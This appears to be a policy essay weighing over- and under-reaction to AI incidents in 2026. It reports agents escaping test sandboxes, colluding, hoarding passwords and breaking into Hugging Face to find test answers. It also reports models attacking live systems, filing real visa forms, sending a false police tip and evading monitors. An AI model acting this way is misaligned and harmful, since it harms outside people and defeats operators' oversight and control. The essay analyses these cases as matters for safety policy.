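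Cruise's closure directly caused few deaths, even if its cars would have become as safe as Waymo's. Crashes kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles on average, so if Cruise had driven that far each year and cut deaths by 90%, it would have saved roughly one life a year. The toll would be much larger if the affair had delayed the whole industry. Robotaxis that drove 1% of all American miles would save about 360 lives a year with the same 90% reduction, so each year's delay in reaching that share would mean about 360 more deaths. But Waymo kept its permits, and its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week less than a year later, so any delay to the industry was probably short.

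### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a private letter ordering it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before applied export controls to AI models or their use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no good way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

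The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the reason for the directive to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Somebody had shown the government that Fable 5 would find software flaws if asked to read a particular program and fix it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had not heard of any jailbreak leading to harm.

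*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At a congressional hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, declined to confirm or deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because letters of this kind do not require it.

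Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June. The models were available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear why officials had changed their minds.

Customers lost access to the two models for two and a half weeks, though Anthropic's older ones still worked. Uncertainty about future interventions may prove more damaging. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about how readily the government would intervene again. At the hearing, a senior Democrat objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler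 seemed to regard the uncertainty as useful. An executive order of 2 June had invited companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and he said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

The order was probably an overreaction. If other public models could do the same thing, withdrawing these two did little to hinder attackers. Export controls were also a strange response to a jailbreak, which Americans can use as easily as foreigners. However, the account of how little the models could do comes from Anthropic, which wanted to sell them again. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order. Officials may have had evidence that they did not share. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but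 wants a statutory process with published reasons. Such a process would also let outsiders judge whether an order was justified.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. The models exploited previously unknown flaws to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

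OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, or separately running copies of the models, left messages for one another and divided up the work, even though they were supposed to work alone. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, while others refused to take part. Collecting access like this fits the definition of power-seeking, although the original goal was only to pass a test. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but had wrongly inferred that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

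The damage was small for such an extensive intrusion. The agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, obtained some private data and many passwords, and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI reported in August that its customers' data was unaffected. A month later, *Fortune* reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and published a first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

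OpenAI took the model mainly responsible out of use and commissioned an outside investigation. Holly Elmore had argued that such an event would not work as a warning unless people already knew what it meant. OpenAI itself called this incident a "warning shot" within six weeks. Many researchers had been expecting something similar. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the best engineers in the world still did not know how to prevent it.

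The breach also led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three incidents in July and a fourth later. In all of them, a mistake in setting up the test had left a Claude model connected to the internet, and the model attacked real systems. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, similar to Carlsmith's example of a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet.

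Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked in most versions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour serious, but not a new kind of misalignment.

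### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped all research in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted this work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so the slowdown was only partly a response to the incident.

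OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It did say that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass the cost of this monitoring on to customers.

Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would call for a pause. But less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and it later admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe.

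OpenAI's first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline, and used a public chatbot service. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown also failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The consequences seem to have been trivial. Still, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, observed that the security upgrades made since July were insufficient.

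The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was stopping all training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with training moved to offline environments.

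OpenAI has since described a central halt system in *Control Room*. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a person or program deciding to intervene, and should do so automatically if the system itself fails. But that decision could take much longer. Under the procedures OpenAI set out in August, its monitors aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In a slow case, an agent could run for an hour before the halt began.

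The pauses delayed some research by a few weeks while rival companies' models remained available, so they easily pass the net-harm test if they made another break-in on the scale of July's much less likely. The second pause suggests that the first was too short or missed a weakness, since better testing in August might have found the gap before an agent did.

### Visa forms, a false police tip and new disclosure demands

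In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. In July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

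The White House reacted within days. Its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had created on 4 October, said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and help repair any harm. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) quotes the task force as calling this "not optional". The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process.

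The day after that, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Unlike the task force's demand, the guidance is voluntary. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains its main definitions:

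- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.
- An event does not count as a control incident if its primary cause was an outsider tricking the agent.

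By these definitions, the visa applications look like a control incident, but the June jailbreak does not. Under the guidance, companies should also keep secure logs, preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Reports of near misses are especially useful for AI, because a system's failures in testing may be the only evidence of what a more capable one would do.

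This was the government's least expensive response and probably its best targeted. The applications did almost no harm, but they showed that an agent could leave a test and act on a government system without its developer noticing for months. Better logs and timely reports address that weakness directly. The main doubt is whether companies will report candidly without a law that protects or compels them. Hoefer points out that an honest report of what engineers knew and when would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

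The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made that worry more concrete. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, in an investigation that began in the summer, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, but neither has yet happened on a scale outsiders can measure.

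An investigation could do a lot of good if it found that companies had misled customers about safety, but it could also discourage the voluntary reports that other agencies had just requested. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI policy might lead officials to single it out for investigations, licensing restrictions or visa action against its staff. Companies list remote risks in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that officials have done this. But if companies expect selective punishment, they have another reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

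### Did hurried patching cause the November outages?

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

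The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on hurried patching. AI systems are finding software flaws much faster than before, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers use the same tools. If the director is right, the outage was harm caused by a response to AI. The case would be unusual, because nobody was reacting to a disaster or even to one particular incident.

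Patches can do serious damage, but delaying them is also dangerous. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. AI was not involved. An organisation that tests every patch for two weeks leaves the flaw open during that time, and a break-in may do much more harm than the outage that testing avoids. An outage of a few hours at one agency suggests that organisations should test the most important systems first and keep a way to undo each change, but it does not show that they are patching too quickly.

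### Too much or too little?

The best example of overreaction is the June order, which affected every user of two models because of a jailbreak that had apparently harmed nobody. Cruise is a weaker example because a company that misleads its regulator can expect to lose a permit. In their other measures of 2026, governments mostly asked for information, which is far less burdensome than a recall or a ban.

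Critics who think governments have done too little point mainly to Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes a bipartisan bill to require safety testing that had not advanced in five months, along with dozens of other stalled bills. Williams (2026), in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, writes that Congress had passed only one bill specifically about AI in its current term, and argues that voluntary pledges are useless without enforcement. In Europe, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did report the breach to the European regulator (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

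Some of the stalled bills may deserve to fail, so a list of them does not show underreaction. The clearest example of underreaction is OpenAI's conduct before July. It had already built monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the hacking tests. It later found that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring a dangerous test would have been a very small burden compared with the investigation and weeks of delay that followed.

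Parekh's description of a hands-off American government is also incomplete. The administration opposed new regulation, but it had withdrawn two models from the market by letter. Without settled rules, officials can do very little for months and then intervene abruptly, so people who complain of too much intervention and people who complain of too little may be describing the same government.

### Klonick's case for a different target

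Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, thinks the aim of the response matters more than its size. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), she argues that OpenAI presented the Hugging Face breach as evidence of its models' power, when it was really a failure by the company. In her account, OpenAI had turned off its safeguards, built a faulty barrier and harmed another business, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She thinks portraying the model as unstoppable makes the company look good and leads politicians to choose the wrong remedy.

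Klonick's main example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large AI companies to build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill has not become law, and by late September Lieu had not attracted enough support for it. Klonick would prefer independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal tests, mandatory incident reports, and liability for harm to others. She warns that a bad rule is hard to replace once people have adapted to it, as with cookie notices on websites.

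Klonick wrote on 29 July, before OpenAI or Anthropic had published its full findings. OpenAI's August findings support much of her criticism. The company had left its monitors off and missed early signs. It also found that when its models had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, they were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. But Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" is too simple, because OpenAI had tested the barrier and the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Her description fits Anthropic's incidents better, since its models reached the internet through a plain configuration error, though Anthropic also found problems with the models as well as the tests.

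The time it took to notice each incident gives some support to both Klonick and Lieu.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or later |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet in training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

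In the first three cases, a kill switch would not have helped until someone noticed the problem, so monitoring and audits would have been more useful. In the fourth, the monitoring worked but the shutdown failed, which is the problem Lieu's bill addresses. OpenAI has since built a kill switch without waiting for a law to require one. It also later called for mandatory national safety rules, although Klonick had noted that it did not call for regulation immediately after the breach.

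The June order fits Klonick's complaint better than the government's other actions do, because it restricted who could use two finished products, while most of the year's break-ins happened inside companies' own tests. The complaint fits the Kill Switch Act less well, because the bill would also have required companies to report safety incidents, which is one of the measures she wants.

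## How could the response to an AI incident become the larger disaster?

After an AI incident more frightening than those of 2026, governments might retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it, shut down networks that billions of people depend on, or attack a rival's AI laboratories. They might also impose bans or take emergency powers that never end.

No AI incident has yet led to any of these outcomes. The evidence for them comes from role-playing exercises and analysis, which can show how a disastrous response might happen but not how likely it is.

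### Blaming the wrong country

RAND, an American research organisation, has explored how officials might respond to a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

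In the scenario, somebody hacks driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

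The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| AI agents | Quickly lock down networks to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

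The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its urgent help. If officials wrongly blamed China, they could start a war between nuclear powers over an attack that had killed 26 people, and lose the partner they most needed to stop the agents. Players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

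Retaliation can require much more certainty than a government is likely to have. Suppose that retaliating against the right country would prevent 10,000 deaths by deterring further attacks, while retaliating against the wrong one would start a conflict that killed 100,000 people. If officials were 80% sure of the culprit, retaliating would prevent 8,000 deaths on average and cause 20,000. It would save lives on balance only if they were more than about 91% sure.

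The exercise is only weak evidence that officials would blame the wrong country. Its designers withheld the attacker's identity, which made an argument about blame almost certain. Smith and colleagues also do not report how many players wanted to retaliate before they knew more. Players in every run suggested investing in better ways to trace attacks, which is a sign of caution. They also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

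Real incidents suggest that tracing an AI system can take days. After Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI took four days to link it to its own models. The delay did little harm because no government was considering retaliation, but four days would be a long time if the target were a power grid during a crisis over Taiwan. Better tracing would help, but it would not be enough. The American government knew within days that al-Qaeda had carried out the September 11 attacks, but it still invaded Iraq.

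### Shutting down too much

Players in the RAND exercise wanted to switch off the machines the agents might use, but doubted the government could do this selectively. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to take them offline, or what the shutdown would do to the economy. Some wanted the public to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Officials in this position might have to either do too little or shut down far more than necessary.

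Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the exercise, examined some of the most extreme options in a separate paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper covers only measures that the United States could carry out quickly and alone against an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

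The most destructive of his three options is to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the resulting pulses damage electronics and power grids below. Vermeer argues that this would make sense only under four conditions:

1. The pulses would have to do enough damage. Buildings shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody can predict the effect without trying it.
2. The United States would need enough suitable weapons.
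3. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would have to hold back from retaliating, although the explosions would look to them exactly like a nuclear first strike.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The third is easy to overlook. If the AI had backup copies, or robots that could withstand the pulse, it would keep running while people lost the computers, telephones and electricity they would need to stop it.

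Shutting down the global internet would be less violent, and could stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. But the internet has no central switch, and many of the organisations that would have to cooperate are outside the United States. A capable AI might also find ways to communicate that people do not normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while banks, factories, emergency services and armed forces struggled to function.

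Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. This would do the least direct damage, and he considers it relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. The main weakness is that a program independent enough to defeat an unrestrained opponent might also be too independent for people to control. The defenders would have an advantage in computing power, because they could give their program whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

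Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and plan with other countries in advance. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but thinks they would probably be better if people could identify specific targets.

His paper is preliminary and does not estimate how many people each option would kill. It also assumes that officials already know they are facing a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes the same assumption when he imagines a "reset" of the world's computers. Overreaction is a danger mainly when officials mistake a small incident for the start of a large one.

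Slow detection would make that mistake more likely, because the least disruptive responses work best before a system has spread. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can turn off a powerful AI system, since it runs on many computers at once. Companies are developing narrower tools, including a Salesforce product that can halt one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, but somebody has to notice a problem before using them. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 in all ten.

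### When would a ruinous shutdown be worth it?

Suppose a global shutdown would kill 100,000 people and have a 10% chance of stopping an AI that might otherwise kill all 8 billion people on Earth. If *p* is the probability that the AI would kill everyone unless stopped, the shutdown saves an average of *p* × 10% × 8 billion lives, or 800 million × *p*. This is more than the 100,000 lives lost in the shutdown if *p* is above 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

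Officials could hardly ever rule out a one in 8,000 chance that an AI was about to kill everyone, so the calculation seems to justify a global shutdown after almost any serious incident. If the chance were exactly one in 8,000 each time, governments would order 8,000 shutdowns, on average, for every one that was needed. Those shutdowns would kill 800 million people, and the one that was needed would still have a 90% chance of failing.

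The calculation also leaves out the chance that the shutdown itself causes a catastrophe. A 1% chance that it starts a war that kills 1 billion people would add 10 million expected deaths, a hundred times as many as the calculation originally counted, and raise the break-even probability from 0.0125% to about 1.3%. If the chance of war were 10%, or if the shutdown had only a 1% chance of working, the break-even probability would rise to more than 10%.

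A less deadly alternative also raises the threshold. Suppose that cutting power to the affected data centres would kill 1,000 people, carry no risk of war and have an 8% chance of stopping the AI. The global shutdown would then improve the chance of success by only two percentage points while causing about 10 million more expected deaths. It would be the better choice only if *p* is above roughly 6%.

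All of these figures are invented, as most of the figures available to officials in a real crisis would be. When the stakes are this extreme, the answer depends almost entirely on small probabilities that nobody can measure, and a response's ordinary downsides hardly affect it. People will conclude that nearly any response is justified if they consider only the chance that the AI kills everyone, and that nearly none is if they consider only the chance of nuclear war.

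Under Cheney's one percent doctrine, officials treated a small chance as a certainty. The shutdown calculation avoids that error by weighting a one in 8,000 chance as exactly that, but it is still misleading unless it also weights the shutdown's own small risks by their probability. Drastic action could still be justified. If there were good evidence that *p* was 20%, the shutdown would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of war. But if the shutdown were more likely to cripple the people fighting the AI than to stop the AI, as Vermeer fears a nuclear pulse might be, higher stakes would only strengthen the case against it.

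### Attacking a rival's AI projects

The country where an incident happens may not be the only one to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

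Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state's project to build vastly superhuman AI endangers its rivals whether it fails or succeeds. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that the major powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have recognised it.

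Under the scheme, a state can expect sabotage as soon as any rival believes that its AI project poses an unacceptable risk. This is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it could turn a contained incident into a conflict. If a laboratory briefly loses control of a system, rival states learn that it might one day lose control of a stronger one. Companies and governments would therefore have a strong reason to hide incidents.

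The threshold for unacceptable risk is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere, and they want states to stay near that level with AI. Carlsmith originally estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which is more than 10,000 times higher. His estimate covers all AI systems, so the risk from one project would be lower, but a government that took Compton's figure literally could justify sabotaging almost any advanced project.

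Critics worry mainly about escalation. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait to confirm that the attack is real. Sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the project succeeds, so governments have a reason to act early on doubtful evidence. They would also lack a trigger as recognisable as a nuclear attack, because nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Bombing a data centre might lead to a wider war even if the project inside it was harmless.

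Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They propose that rival powers make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also recommend improving cyberattack capabilities so that nobody needs to use missiles. They argue that the alternatives are worse, because states could not verify a voluntary halt, and one country's race for a monopoly would provoke its rivals anyway.

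Some of these safeguards conflict. The paper calls on governments to make sure that nobody can misread an act of sabotage, but it also favours covert attacks that are hard to tell from ordinary technical failures. Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so a government that expected sabotage could easily blame a rival for a software bug. Officials would then face the same problem as the players in RAND's exercise.

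Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These examples show that fear of a rival's breakthrough can make preventive attacks seem reasonable even to cautious people. But neither attack took place, which shows that governments can also resist the temptation.

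Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, suggests that the temptation could be strong with AI. It concerned artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real officials might be more careful, since they would have to live with the consequences. But normal procedures often give somebody time to point out that the evidence is weak.

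A less aggressive strategy is to make countries better able to withstand a rival's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This would make a rival's project less frightening and reduce the pressure to attack it early, but it would help less against an AI that escaped everyone's control.

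### A ban that never ends

A peaceful response could still do enormous harm if it lasted too long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, told UnHerd in November 2023 that he had started to worry about overreaction. According to the extracts in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he thought it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He feared that AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared to say anything positive about it. If attitudes kept changing as they had over the previous year, he said, the result would be "a kind of permanent ban on AI". He compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely.

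Bostrom still considered a permanent ban unlikely, and he wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time. Many people who worry about AI agree that never building it would be a great loss, but disagree with him mainly about how likely that is. Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the LessWrong dispute, replied that underreaction was far more likely and would do far more harm. He added that a society that survived the arrival of advanced AI would probably have been overcautious in some ways, because nobody gets such things exactly right.

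The harm a ban does depends heavily on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year pause would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a 40-year ban only if it reduced that chance by more than about 30 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the thresholds fall to 0.075 and 3 points, but the long ban is still much harder to justify.

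Bostrom has since developed this argument in more detail in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best course may be to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

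The paper's conclusion depends on counting only people who are alive now. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who also counted future generations should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. If advanced AI is necessary for a very good future, a permanent ban looks bad on both views. They disagree about a delay of several decades, which looks terrible if only people alive now count but trivial if future generations count too.

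How long a pause is likely to last depends partly on how it begins. Bostrom points out that if the leading company pauses on its own, it will probably start again once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium has no such natural end, and an international one is even less likely to end by itself, because the work could not continue in any country. geopolitic.ro (2025) describes one of eight scenarios from a RAND report, called The Corked Bottle, in which the world halts the development of artificial general intelligence after a large AI malfunction. The scenario illustrates a possible future and is not a forecast.

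Enforcing a long ban could require lasting emergency powers. Governments would have to know who owned large numbers of advanced chips and how the owners used them. If researchers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of people. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Whoever issued the authorisations might be able to stop a dangerous system without closing down the internet, but would also decide who could use advanced computers. A government might be as reluctant to give up that power as Hungary's was to give up its emergency powers after Covid-19.

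So far, restrictions on AI such as the order against Anthropic's two models have ended within weeks. Companies and armed forces also have strong reasons to resist a long halt. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity never builds artificial general intelligence at between 1% and 10%, assuming it is not too difficult technically and civilisation survives the next few decades. That is a personal guess made three years before the incidents of 2026, none of which was frightening enough to test it.

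## How does AI differ from the earlier cases?

AI differs from terrorism, nuclear power and Covid-19 in ways that affect how strongly governments are likely to respond and how much harm a strong response could do. Most of the differences could make the response either stronger or weaker, but rivalry and the industry's influence mostly make governments more likely to do too little.

### A small incident as evidence of a large danger

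Suppose there is a 10% chance that current methods of building AI produce dangerous systems. An incident then occurs that is five times as likely if the methods are dangerous as if they are safe, say 50% rather than 10%. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the methods are dangerous in 100, and the incident happens in 50 of those and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. After the incident, the chance that the methods are dangerous is 50 in 140, or about 36%.

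If dangerous systems would eventually cause $1 trillion of damage, an incident raises the expected loss from $100 billion to about $360 billion. A measure that halved the danger would then be worth up to $180 billion, even if the incident itself had cost only $1 million. A response can therefore cost far more than the incident did and still be proportionate to the risk. By the same reasoning, a period without an incident should be somewhat reassuring, because it lowers the chance of danger to about 6%.

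The factor of five is hard to estimate because it depends on how often such incidents would happen even if the systems were safe. Suppose a dangerous system misbehaves badly once in 10,000 runs and a safe one once in 50,000. After 1,000 runs, dangerous systems are nearly five times as likely as safe ones to have caused at least one incident. After 100,000 runs, an incident is almost certain with dangerous systems and 86% likely with safe ones, so the original 10% probability that the systems are dangerous should rise only to about 11%.

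Public records of AI incidents do not show how many times the systems were run. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that incident databases cannot be used to measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents is reported. They suggest that expert panels interpret the databases, much as epidemiologists work with incomplete reports of disease. AI companies could better estimate the risk from their own systems, since they know how many times they ran them.

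People also disagree about what an incident shows. Gwern gives the example of Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in early 2023. Some people took the threats as a warning, while others saw an "easily patched minor bug". A full explanation might settle such arguments, but developers can rarely give one. According to If Anyone Builds It, they usually retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

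Even people who agree on how much a piece of evidence should change the odds may end up with very different estimates of the risk. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. That multiplies the odds by about ten, and the same factor would take somebody who started at 10% to more than 50%.

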